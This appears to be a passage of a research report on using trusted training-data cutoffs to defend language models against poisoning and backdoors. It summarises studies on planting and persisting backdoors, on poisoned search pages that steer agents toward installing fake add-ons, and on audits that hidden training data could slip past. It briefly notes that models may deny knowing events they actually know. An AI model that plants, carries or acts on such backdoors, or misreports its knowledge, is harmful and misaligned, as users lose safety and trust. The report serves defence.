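Research on lookahead bias is useful for enforcing a trusted cutoff, but its goal is different: to keep out information about the future. A 2018 spam comment with a hidden trigger reveals nothing about the future, so it does no harm to an economist's 2019 model, but a developer worried about poisoning would want to exclude it. An accurate sentence about Finland joining NATO ruins a forecasting test but is harmless as training data. It matters to the developer only as evidence that somebody could change the page after the cutoff.

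Content checks are therefore much weaker against an attacker than the forecasting studies might suggest. They look for mentions of events after the cutoff, and an attacker doesn't need to mention any. If somebody adds a trigger phrase and some gibberish to the brake-pad page in 2024, nothing in the added text reveals the year.

Forecasting research can also tolerate more error than protection from tampering can. A forecasting researcher can probably accept leaks in 1.37% of search results. If the same share of the 9.7 billion cleaned web documents behind Olmo 3 had changed after the cutoff, about 133 million documents would be affected, and an attacker may need to tamper with only 250.

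The choice between two old versions can depend on the goal. Wang and colleagues used the last version of each Wikipedia article before their cutoff date to give a forecaster the latest news. A developer who wants to avoid tampering should choose a version that editors had left in place for a few weeks, since the last one may contain vandalism that somebody undid an hour later.

### New tools on old text

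A developer who starts with only old captures can still bring in later information while processing them, for example through a quality filter. Li and colleagues based their monthly datasets on an existing recipe but left out its last step, a classifier that picks out good pages. The classifier's makers had trained it on data from all the months, so information from 2022 would have affected which pages it picked from 2013.

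A newer filter poses a fairly small poisoning risk because it can favour some old pages over others but can't change their text. An attacker who had corrupted the filter would still need poisoned pages from before the cutoff for it to select. Without the filter, the model would train on worse pages. A reasonable compromise is to use the newer filter's recipe but retrain its classifier on data from before the cutoff.

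Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, are also trained on data. Luo and colleagues trained their own on the historical texts so that its vocabulary would contain no modern words. This takes few resources, so a developer with a strict cutoff might as well do the same.

Software that writes text poses a more serious problem. Levine and colleagues found that modern systems for transcribing scanned pages were more accurate than older ones but sometimes inserted modern facts. Older systems made so many errors that a model trained on their output learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70%. Avoiding new transcription software can therefore make training less efficient for a developer who needs old scanned documents.

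Synthetic rewrites go further, because a newer model chooses nearly every word. If a developer has a 2026 model rewrite a page captured in 2021, the developer should date the result to 2026. The same applies to questions and answers written by a newer model. Yan and colleagues' restriction on vocabulary keeps out new names and terms, but it may not keep out everything. Clarke and colleagues used lists of numbers that contained no German to pass on a habit of answering in German.

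This creates a dilemma, since rewriting also removed almost all of the gibberish backdoors that Graf and colleagues planted. They rewrote the text with GPT-4o-mini, which came out in 2024, so its output would fail a cutoff at the end of 2022. A developer could use a rewriting model trained only on data from before the cutoff, but it would probably write worse.

A newer model can influence training even if none of its words end up in the data. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate their model's answers and trained the model to get higher ratings. After this stage, an early version answered in bulleted lists, which don't fit the style of 1930. They hope to use their own historical models as judges in future.

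### What each test discards

The table ranks the tests from strongest to weakest protection against tampering. The percentages come from different kinds of text, so they give only a rough idea of how large each test's downside is.

| Test | What can still get in | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Capture by the cutoff in an intact archive | Anything planted before the capture | All text that no archive had copied in time |
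| Dated version in a website's own edit history | The same, plus changes by whoever runs the website | All websites without a public history |
| Catalogue date of a book, with checks of its origin and content | Modern editions and translations, up to 0.38% of the text (Kocur) | At most about 1% of documents (Kocur) |
| Date filter with a content check | Tampering that mentions no later event, and about 1.4% to 1.5% of results with later facts (Ma and colleagues, Murphy) | 16% of pages (Wang and colleagues), 39% (Murphy) or 57% to 60% (Ma and colleagues) |
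| Date filter or printed date alone | Any rewritten or backdated page; about a third of search results had later information (El Lahib and colleagues) | Pages with a late date or no date |

The strongest test can exclude a lot of text that was written before the cutoff, because archives miss so much. About a third of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot came from addresses it hadn't visited before. Some of that text is surely older than 2022, but a developer who finds it only now can't prove it.

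Still, the capture test is the only one in the table worth relying on for ordinary web pages. The content check can miss a careful attacker even after discarding more than half of the material. An edit history is a good substitute for the capture test where one exists, as on Wikipedia.

Books deserve an exception to the capture test. A 2026 scan of a 1913 book fails it, but nobody can rewrite the printed copies that libraries already own. If the book matters, the developer can compare the scan with one that another library made from its own copy of the same edition. Scanning errors will cause many small differences, but an added paragraph would be easy to spot.

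## Adding recent knowledge without trusting all recent data

By December 2026, a model with a cutoff at the end of 2022 is four years out of date. A developer who needs a more current model can add recent knowledge without training on everything up to last month. They can give some sources a later cutoff than others, train the model on a small vetted set of recent text in a separate stage, or use retrieval, which lets the model look up documents when it answers. They can also leave out a recent claim until independent sources agree on it.

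### Different cutoffs for different sources

The risk of a recent page depends on who could have changed it and who would have noticed. A developer can therefore keep an early date for the open web and set later dates for sources where somebody checks the text. One possible set of rules is:

| Source | Newest text to admit | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Open web, including blogs and forums | End of 2022 | Benefit from text planted before 2023 |
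| English Wikipedia | Versions that editors have left in place for a few weeks | Write a credible error that nobody notices |
| Newspapers | Articles at least a month old, with any corrections | Deceive a reporter or break into the newspaper's systems |
| Software documentation | Signed releases at least a month old | Steal a maintainer's key or get a bad change past the reviewers |
| Statutes and official statistics | The official edition, as soon as it appears | Break into the publisher's systems |

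A signed release is a file with a digital signature, which lets anyone check that it came from whoever holds the maintainers' secret key. The signature doesn't show that the maintainers read every line.

These rules have to apply to the text as well as the web address. A newspaper's page can have readers' comments under the article and a sponsored article beside it, and the developer should remove both. Getting the articles directly from the publisher is safer than accepting whatever its domain returns.

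News and software documentation were among the fastest-ageing kinds of text in the tests by Li and colleagues, so adding a few sources could probably recover much of the knowledge lost to an old cutoff. But a government's propaganda newspaper may have very strict editors and still be dishonest, so the developer also has to consider what a publisher might gain from misleading a model.

People who publish without an editor lose the most. If the cycling club rewrote its hub-gear guide in 2024, the model would learn only the old version. A club founded in 2024 would be missing altogether, as would a local news site with one reporter or a patient's careful blog about a rare disease.

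A consistent rule would impose a longer wait on languages with few moderators than on English. Most of the other Wikipedias that Carlini and colleagues examined were easier to poison than the English one, and editors of small wikis often take longer to undo edits. These languages already have less text, and the longer wait would leave their speakers with a model that is more out of date in their own language than in English.

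A developer could pay people who read these languages to review recent text, and could approve some small sites one by one. This is feasible for thousands of sites but not millions. An attacker could also use the list of approved sites by waiting for a domain on it to expire and then buying it. The developer would therefore have to keep checking who owns each site.

### Training on a small set of recent text

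Continued pretraining is easier to secure if the model needs only a little recent text. Öncel and colleagues tested whether a little is enough on their six small models from the OLMo 2, Llama and Gemma 3 families, using web pages crawled from March 2024 onwards, or from mid-August 2024 for Gemma. They compared 6 billion tokens from the pages that scored highest for educational value with 40 billion tokens from a broader selection.

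The larger set did not improve results on news questions for two of the three models in this comparison, and it raised the third model's score only from 0.49 to 0.51. Going through the smaller set seven times didn't help either, and in the two models checked, scores levelled off within the first third of training.

Six billion tokens is about a thousandth of Olmo 3's training mix. At a thousand tokens per page, that is still about six million pages, too many for anyone to read. A high educational score is not evidence that a page is free of poison. But a developer could plausibly collect this much text from publishers it has chosen to trust.

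The small average gains on news questions hide a lot of forgetting. The table shows what happened to the models' answers to true-or-false questions about events after their cutoffs, as a percentage of all such questions.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 25.3% | 13.1% | +12.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 20.6% | 15.6% | +5.1 |
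| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 18.1% | 13.2% | +4.9 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 21.5% | 16.7% | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0% | 14.2% | +1.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 10.7% | 11.8% | −1.1 |

Across all training runs, the models lost roughly 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. Some of these changes are probably guesses that came out differently the second time, since small models guess a lot on true-or-false questions. But the update also changed answers about events from before the cutoff. OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters corrected 26.0% of those and lost 9.3%. An update can therefore damage knowledge from trusted data even if the new text is honest.

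Gains tended to be larger in models that had originally trained on less text for their size. If this pattern holds more widely, a commercial model already trained on an enormous amount of text may gain less from an update.

### Undoing an update

Adding recent text in a separate stage lets the developer save a copy of the model from before the update. If somebody finds poison in the recent text, the developer can remove the bad documents and repeat the update from the saved model. If the recent text had been mixed into the main training run, the developer would have to repeat the whole run.

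An adapter makes this even simpler. It is a small set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) added to the original model. The developer trains only these added weights, so removing them restores the original model exactly. In the two models that Öncel and colleagues tried, large enough adapters learned about as much as full training did.

However, Öncel and colleagues recommend updating a model before instruction tuning, so a developer who removes the update would normally have to repeat the instruction tuning too. Starting every update from the same old model also helps, because if each month's update builds on the last one and the poison arrived in March, the developer has to discard the March update and every later one. None of these measures helps against a backdoor that nobody discovers.

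### Whether late poison is worse

Poison in the recent text could be either more or less effective because that text comes near the end of training. Souly and colleagues took copies of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and just before the end. They trained each copy on poisoned text with the same learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. Each copy learned the backdoor after about four batches, so the amount of clean text the model had already seen made little difference.

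The training that follows the poisoned data matters more. In the fine-tuning experiments, enough clean training after the poison reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero. A backdoor planted early has to persist through much more clean training than one planted late.

But the learning rate usually falls towards the end of training, which weakens the effect of poisoned data added late. When Souly and colleagues lowered the rate steadily during fine-tuning, poisoned examples placed at the very end failed. In another experiment, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a learning rate 16 times higher cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. Halder and colleagues also found that a model's sensitivity to cruder poison changed as pretraining went on.

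Developers normally raise the learning rate again for continued pretraining, because otherwise the model would learn few new facts. The higher rate probably also makes the model learn poisoned data more easily, so developers shouldn't assume that a short final update is harmless.

The developer also can't count on later training stages to remove the effects of poisoned data. The 2025 paper *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* argues that these effects often fade because the attacker can't control the later stages. Results from Souly and colleagues seem to support this, since 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened a backdoor that made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German. But those examples taught the model to answer in English, the behaviour the backdoor disrupted, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't write such examples.

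Some backdoors last much longer. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes one designed to persist, which still worked at least 98% of the time after two rounds of clean fine-tuning on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in command-running agents was barely visible straight after pretraining, because the model hadn't yet learned the format of agent requests. It appeared after clean instruction tuning taught the model that format. A developer who tests an update before instruction tuning could therefore approve a poisoned model.

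Accepting a small risk at every training stage may be more dangerous than it looks, because weak attacks can combine. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning either the instruction examples or the data for the model that scores answers had little effect, but poisoning both produced a working backdoor.

### False facts in an update

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) studied false facts instead of backdoors. They continued pretraining models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on true and false statements about 52 well-known facts. For example, the false statements said that hockey is played with a ball instead of a puck. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. When half were false, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time.

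Scores on a test of common sense fell sharply, but scores on a test of truthfulness mostly stayed the same, so the truthfulness test wouldn't have revealed the problem. The percentages are weak evidence about a real update, because most of its text would be about other things. Still, based on these results, true statements about the same fact seem to offer some protection.

Older training data doesn't protect a model from false claims about recent events. It contains thousands of correct statements about hockey pucks, but none about last month's election. If a false report about the election gets into the update, there may be very little correct information to counter it.

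### Looking things up instead

For simple facts, retrieval can replace most of the missing knowledge. For *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, such as a footballer's club or the head of a company. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 23.3% of 103 open questions correctly. With search, Luna and six other model set-ups got between 85.8% and 95.4% right, not counting questions they declined to answer. The researchers ensured that the search results always included the right page, but Luna did about as well (93.5%) with its own web search.

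Most of the remaining problems occurred when models didn't open the pages. With its own search tool, Luna answered from the short extracts in the search results more than half the time. In one case it confirmed that Alex Chriss was head of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over. Across the seven set-ups, answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page and 1.3% of the time when it opened a page and cited it.

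Supplying the page automatically helps a lot. Google's Gemma 4 accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the page itself, and none when the researchers supplied it. The smaller Qwen3 8B accepted 8 of 49 even with the page supplied. Walters and colleagues examined its internal layers and found that in such failures the new club ranked above the old one for some layers, then fell below it just before the answer.

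A controlled collection of documents can be more accurate than the open web as well as safer. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested models on 312 questions about German law. In one, a tenant emails an objection to an eviction in February 2025. Such objections had to be in writing and signed until the end of 2024, but an email has been enough since then. Their system worked out the date of the events in each question and retrieved only the version of the law in force on that date. This improved answers substantially for every type of question. Open web search helped much less reliably, and tended to favour the current law even when an older version applied.

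Retrieval is less effective when a question needs background rather than just a fact. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) asked models to predict events in the daily news. Giving them recent articles improved their predictions, but the predictions still got worse over time. In *HiFi-RAG* (2025), a better prompt raised the word overlap between a model's answers and the reference answers from 0.20 to 0.28 for events after February 2025. Adding search raised it to 0.29, so search seems to have helped little on this measure.

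### Poisoned search results

Retrieval also gives attackers a new way to influence a model's answers. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced one or three of the ten search results with pages that promoted a particular product or service, and counted how often the model recommended it. The table gives averages over all 13 models.

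| What the attacker controlled | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in one page | 0.3% |
| The search extract for one page | 1.2% |
| False evidence hidden in one page | 2.4% |
| One page posing as a respected institution | 14.2% |
| Three pages that seemed to agree independently | 24.8% |
| Three pages that cited one another | 37.2% |

The models were fairly good at ignoring hidden commands but much worse at recognising fake evidence. The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product, GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4%. A prompt telling models to examine their sources and look for signs of manipulation lowered the rate for the three models it was tested on, but only to between 6.1% and 24.6%.

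These figures overstate the risk of an ordinary search, since Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already got the pages into the top results. But an attacker who manages this doesn't have to get through a crawler, a filter or a waiting period, so a page can affect answers the same day it is posted.

Harm from a poisoned page in a model's search results is usually easier to limit than harm stored in its weights. The page affects only people who ask a related question while it is in the results. Once somebody reports it, the developer can block it and use the logs to find the answers that relied on it. A backdoor is in every copy of the model and can affect anyone whose input contains the trigger. The developer can't simply delete one document from the weights or, if the model is free to download, recall the copies.

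A single bad answer can still do lasting damage. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini about add-ons for OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, and supplied three fake pages that recommended an invented add-on. In all ten tests, the model gave the command to install it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, but it also gave no useful answer in any of the ten tests without fake pages.

A model that uses retrieval still needs clean weights. One trigger Hu and colleagues used was a rare string of characters that an attacker could put on a web page for the agent to read. If the model already has the backdoor, the search tool can activate it by retrieving such a page.

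### When several sources agree

Requiring agreement is a natural defence against a single bad source. If an attacker controls each of *k* sources with probability *p*, and the sources are independent, the probability that all of them are false is

*p*^*k*.

With *p* = 5% and three sources, this is about one in 8,000. But if two of the sources copied the third, it is still 5%.

Attackers can also fake agreement between sources. On Gemini 3 Flash, Chen and colleagues' attack succeeded 39% of the time with one fake source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a page from the same fake institution made almost no difference. The model's answers evidently depended on how many different sources agreed, but not on whether those sources were independent. A rule that only counted websites would have the same weakness, because an attacker could satisfy it by registering three cheap domains.

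The developer should therefore count sources as one if they share an owner, use nearly the same wording, cite each other or rely on the same news agency report. This won't catch a careful attacker, who can hide the ownership and have a language model write each page differently. Choosing the list of sources before the claim appears is safer, because the attacker then has to deceive or break into several established publishers.

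This rule also rejects some true claims. A newspaper's exclusive has only one source at first, and a small town may have only one newspaper. Checking whether sources agree also does little against backdoors in training data, because a trigger followed by gibberish contains no claim to check.

### A plan for a coding assistant

Suppose a company wants to build a coding assistant in December 2026. It could start with a model trained on open web pages and code from before 2023. When a programmer opens a project, the assistant's software checks which version of each library the project uses and loads the documentation from that version's signed release.

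The software should do this automatically every time, because models often fail to detect that their knowledge is out of date. Cipollone and colleagues found that describing the required function in words from its documentation raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, while stating the library's version number added nothing. In *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026), retrieving documentation gave moderate gains and made models the most cautious about functions the maintainers wanted to retire.

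The assistant then runs the code with the project's own libraries and corrects any errors. Even when models did not run their code, Ashik and colleagues raised the share of working programs by about 11 percentage points by having them reason about the documentation and review what they had written.

The company could also continue pretraining the model on the manuals and release notes of a few hundred popular libraries. Waiting six months before using them would do little harm, since programmers are slow to adopt new versions. The company should leave out forum answers, bug reports and the notes that programmers attach to code changes, because Hu and colleagues' most successful poison looked just like this kind of text. One example was a note about a routine repair, which said that a certain folder required a command to download and run a script. The trigger was a company's name in a file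 path, so the victim's own computer could supply it.

A search for commands of this kind would find many of these documents but also many legitimate installation guides, so a person would have to review the matches. The company should be strict here because a backdoor in an agent that runs commands could give an attacker control of the whole computer, while an outdated function name often causes an error that the programmer can see and fix. For the same reason, the assistant should ask before it runs anything it has downloaded.

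Using agreement between websites to decide what to trust would make this assistant worse. Thousands of old pages describe scipy.histogram as available, and only SciPy's maintainers can say that it has been removed.

### A plan for a news assistant

A news assistant could start with the same old model, but a month's wait would defeat its purpose. It should search a fixed list of publishers in several countries and languages, open the full articles and give the model their dates. For a serious or disputed claim, it should look for two publishers that did their own reporting. If it finds only one, it can still answer, but it should name the publisher and tell the user that nobody else has confirmed the story.

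Training this assistant on each day's news would be a mistake. The measured gains are small, the model loses some of what it learned earlier, and a hoax could stay in the weights long after the newspaper corrects it. With retrieval, the assistant can fetch the corrected article the next time somebody asks.

Some training on recent text would still provide useful background, since a model without training data from after 2022 may not recognise people in the news or choose suitable search terms. The company could train a new adapter each year on Wikipedia articles that editors had left unchanged for several weeks, always starting from the original model.

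The plans differ mainly because code, unlike news, has an official source and a quick test. The coding assistant can wait for a signed release and check the result. The news assistant has to answer before anyone can be sure, so it will sometimes be wrong. If an agency sends out a false report and every newspaper on the list prints it, the assistant will repeat it until the first correction appears.

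## Testing and reporting the cutoff of a finished model

The coding and news assistants both start from a model whose web data supposedly ends in 2022. Unless the company trained that model itself, it must rely on the developer's claim about the date, because a model's weights don't record where each fact came from. Outsiders can estimate the effective cutoff by testing the model's knowledge, or they can ask the developer for evidence about the files. Testing is much cheaper, but it reveals little about poisoning.

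### Finding the version of Wikipedia a model knows best

Cheng and colleagues introduced the method that later work builds on. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version. A model better predicts text that resembles its training data, so the month with the lowest perplexity is an estimate of the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

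Perplexities from different models aren't comparable, so the researchers averaged the articles for each month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%, and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1:

relative perplexity in month *m* = (*P(m)* − *P*(lowest)) / (*P*(highest) − *P*(lowest)).

Suppose a model's average is 12 on versions from 2018, 10 on 2019, 9 on 2020 and 11 on 2021. The rescaled values are 1, 0.33, 0 and 0.67, so the estimate is 2020, the year with the lowest value. The low point is often broad, and Cheng and colleagues advise reading the result as a range of dates.

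The method worked well for models trained only on the Pile, a public collection of text from 2020. Their perplexity was lowest on versions of Wikipedia from March 2020, the month of the Wikipedia dump in the Pile. The RedPajama models' data included a dump from March 2023, but their perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for near-copies of the articles and matched each one to the closest monthly version. Over 80% of the Wikipedia copies in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, whose snapshots contain a lot of old text, and deduplication had missed copies that differed only in details such as citation numbers. The Pile used much less Common Crawl data and included its Wikipedia dump three times, which outweighed the stray copies. The estimated cutoff was earlier for models trained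 on a deduplicated Pile.

The developers of another model, FalconRW, excluded Wikipedia's own website from the data. The model still learned Wikipedia articles from copies on other websites, and it learned the versions from around January 2020 best. So even if a developer sets a separate rule for Wikipedia, a malicious edit that the rule would reject can enter the data through a copy on another site.

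The test takes little computation. For the three models the researchers checked, any sample of more than 50 articles gave the same date as the full set, and the dates for small and large versions of the same model matched. In 2026, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* applied the published code to five more models. But the test requires the probability that the model assigns to each token, which developers of commercial models usually don't provide for text that the tester chooses.

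### Asking about dated events

For commercial models, testers can ask questions and score the answers. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model write about 8,400 questions from them. They read every question and kept the 1,713 whose answers nobody could have known before the event, or about seven for each week of news. For example, they rejected a question asking for the date of the Jewish New Year in 2022 but kept one asking when Disney announced Bob Iger's return as chief executive.

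Each model had to answer briefly or write "I don't know". Another model compared the answers with the correct ones and gave 0, 1 or 2 points, and its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions. The researchers then put the scores in order of date and used an algorithm called PELT to find sudden drops. In its usual form, PELT divides the scores into segments so as to minimise

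Σ (score − average of its segment)² + β × (number of breaks),

where β is a penalty that prevents it from adding a break for every small change. If six scores are 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, the sum is 6 without a break and 0 with a break in the middle, so PELT adds the break if β is less than 6.

The table compares the breaks with the developers' dates and with the models' own answers about their cutoffs.

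| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Detected breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
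| Gemma 3, 4 billion | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | June 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-20b | June 2024 | September 2021 | July 2023 |

The February 2023 breaks are suspicious because Pęzik and colleagues found one between 19 and 26 February for eleven models from nine companies, which are unlikely to have all stopped collecting data in the same week. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in that month and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained it on data up to early 2023 and added a smaller amount of newer data later. But the questions may have become harder around February 2023, or the web may contain less text about later events. The last break is a better guide to the cutoff, and for most of the models in the table it is within about three months of the developer's date.

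### Three dates for gpt-oss-120b

The dates disagree most for the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025. Pęzik and colleagues give July 2024 as OpenAI's date for both, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives June 2024, and its developer page, *gpt-oss-120b*, gives 1 June. For gpt-oss-120b, the detected break is nine months before the June date, and the model's own answer is almost three years before it.

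Pęzik and colleagues conclude that the model's reliable knowledge effectively ended in September 2023. That reasonably describes what a user would notice, but it doesn't show that OpenAI reported the wrong date. According to the model card, the training data focused on science, technology, mathematics, coding and general knowledge, so it may have included little news from 2024. Even on events before the break, the model averaged only 0.72 points, compared with 1.67 for Grok-4. The timing of the break also varies with model size. It came two months earlier for the smaller gpt-oss model than for the larger one, and four months earlier for the smaller Gemma model than for its larger counterpart, although the developers give each pair the same cutoff.

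The model's own answer is the least useful of the three dates. When asked for its cutoff, a model may repeat something from its training data or a date that its software has put before the question, but it doesn't look up its training records. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examined chat templates, the fixed text that software adds around a user's message, and found a cutoff line in those for Llama, Mistral, gpt-oss, Granite and SmolLM3. Llama's line gives December 2023, the same date the Llama 3 models gave. The gpt-oss answer of September 2021 is harder to explain, unless the line was missing in the test or the model ignored it.

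A model's denial isn't good evidence of its cutoff either. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model can have information about events from a few months after its stated cutoff even if it denies this. Testers can also place the cutoff too late, because a model's instructions may mention recent events. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes Anthropic's instructions for Claude Opus 5, which describe a dispute over export controls from after the model's training cutoff. Testers should therefore turn off search, remove the standard instructions where they can, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

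### Why a good result doesn't prove a trusted cutoff

These tests can cast serious doubt on a claimed cutoff. If a developer says that all its data is from before 2023, but the model correctly answers hundreds of questions about 2024 without search or other help, the training data included newer text. A few correct answers wouldn't be enough. Pęzik and colleagues asked one model 252 questions about events after its cutoff, and it still got full marks on 7.9% of them through guesses and scoring errors.

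*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026), another test of this kind, put the cutoff of DeepSeek-V4-Flash at July 2025. *Re-Search* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's training-data summary for the EU gives a date of about May 2025. The two-month difference could easily be measurement error, but a measured cutoff later than the stated one deserves an explanation, because the model may have been trained on data from after the stated date.

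A result that fits the claim is much weaker evidence. Suppose a developer trains on 10 billion pages from before 2023 and adds a million from last month, about 0.01% of the total. The newer pages would probably have no visible effect on a test with seven news questions a week, but 250 of them could be enough to plant a backdoor, even if none of those mentioned a recent event.

A model's old knowledge also doesn't show that its training files were old. RedPajama's models matched the Wikipedia of mid-2019 best, but their training data included web pages that Common Crawl captured as late as January 2023, more than three years later.

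### Proving which files went into the training

Only the developer's records can provide stronger proof. Before training, the developer publishes the root of its list of file hashes so it can't change the list later without detection. During training, it records the order of the data, the program and its settings, and saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals. An auditor later picks some of these intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next using the listed data, and checks that the weights match. The auditor also compares the listed files with the archive's own hashes and capture dates.

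Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud developed methods of this kind in 2023 and called the goal a "proof of training data". They also proposed a check that needs less computation. A model predicts a piece of text unusually well for a short time after training on it, so the auditor can test a saved copy of the model on the data it supposedly trained on just before the copy was saved. If the model does no better on this data than on other text, the developer may have listed data that it never used. Their methods caught every attack that researchers had published against earlier schemes for proving how a model was trained. But testing saved copies in this way is better at showing that the model trained on the listed data than at showing that it trained on nothing else, and unlisted data is the main worry for a trusted cutoff.

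Repeating part of the training is affordable for a large company. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to train gpt-oss-120b. Repeating 1% of that would take 21,000 hours and cost about $42,000, assuming a price of $2 an hour. Storage is a bigger problem. The model has 117 billion parameters, so a thousand saved copies at two bytes per parameter would fill 234 terabytes. To restart training exactly, the auditor would also need the optimiser's state (the running averages that guide each change to the weights), which usually takes up more space than the weights.

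A check of 1% can also miss a lot. If the auditor repeats a share *f* of the intervals and the developer used unlisted data in *m* of them, the probability that the auditor repeats none of those is about

(1 − *f*)^*m*.

With *f* = 1%, an auditor would miss data hidden in a single interval 99% of the time. If the developer had instead hidden one document in each of 250 intervals, the auditor would miss all of them only 8% of the time, but would have to notice the effect of a single extra document. Large training runs usually don't give exactly the same weights twice, because chips can add numbers in a different order each time, so the auditor has to tolerate small differences. The effect of one document could well be indistinguishable from these differences.

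The auditor also needs access to the data and the weights, which most companies treat as trade secrets. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle remove this need, because it lets a company prove that it did a computation correctly without revealing the inputs. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported that proving one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters took about 15 minutes. Newer methods may be faster, but gpt-oss-120b has more than ten thousand times as many parameters, and a training run has thousands of steps. For large models, it is more realistic to give an auditor access under a confidentiality agreement.

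Publishing the data avoids the secrecy problem. Cheng and colleagues could explain the RedPajama result only because they could search the training data. In the Allen Institute for AI's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), Marc Marone, one of the researchers, says they applied the same methods to some closed models but couldn't verify the findings as they could for Olmo, the institute's open model.

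Even a perfect proof would show only that the training followed the list, not that the listed files were free of poison.

### What developers publish in late 2026

Leading developers now generally give a knowledge cutoff, but most of them give one date for the whole model.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Other information about dates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | June 2026 | System card dated 1 September 2026 |
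| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | Separate summary for the EU |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | January 2025 for some subjects |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | Google may update the model later |
| Gemma 4 | January 2025 | Google may update the model later |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the training data as a mix of public information from the web, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and gives a single date of June 2026 for all of it. The system card came out at most three months after the data ended, which left little time to find tampering in the newest pages. Claude 3 Opus, with a stated cutoff of August 2023, was released at least six months later, in March 2024. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists cutoff dates for several models, so users can at least compare them.

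OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives an exact day for the cutoff, which shows how current the model is but doesn't identify which copies of web pages the company relied on. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) is more informative because it warns that the model's knowledge of some subjects ends in January 2025, fourteen months before the stated cutoff. Gemini 3 Pro also has a January 2025 cutoff, so Google may have added newer data to an older model, although the warning could have other explanations.

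A short delay doesn't prove that a developer was careless, because the newest data may have come from a few publishers that the developer had vetted, while the open web pages were much older. A single date can't show whether this was the case, and none of the dates in the table is a trusted cutoff.

### What the EU and security agencies ask for

The EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. The European Commission's template for this summary has a field for the latest date on which the developer acquired or collected training data. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google (2026) entered the model's knowledge cutoff and added that it may periodically update its models after this date. Google gave the same kind of answer for Gemma 4. A knowledge cutoff isn't quite the date the template requests, because a company can collect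 data long after the last event that the model can describe well.

The field is also awkward for a developer with a trusted cutoff, because it asks for the download date. If the developer downloaded a 2022 snapshot in February 2026, answering "February 2026" would make the model look less protected than it is, so the developer should also give the capture date.

Many summaries are vague or hard to find. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project based at Trinity College Dublin, had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them from A+ to F. It also listed 46 models, including gpt-oss, that seemed to need a summary but for which it could find none. GPT-6 Astra's summary got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and the summary for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 got C and D+. Two models from the French company Pleias got A+ for both. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training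 Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the summaries are meant to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data, so a high grade doesn't mean that the data is safe from tampering.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and the EU's AI Office is investigating whether developers comply. Fines may improve the summaries, but outsiders still couldn't check individual files using only a date and a general description.

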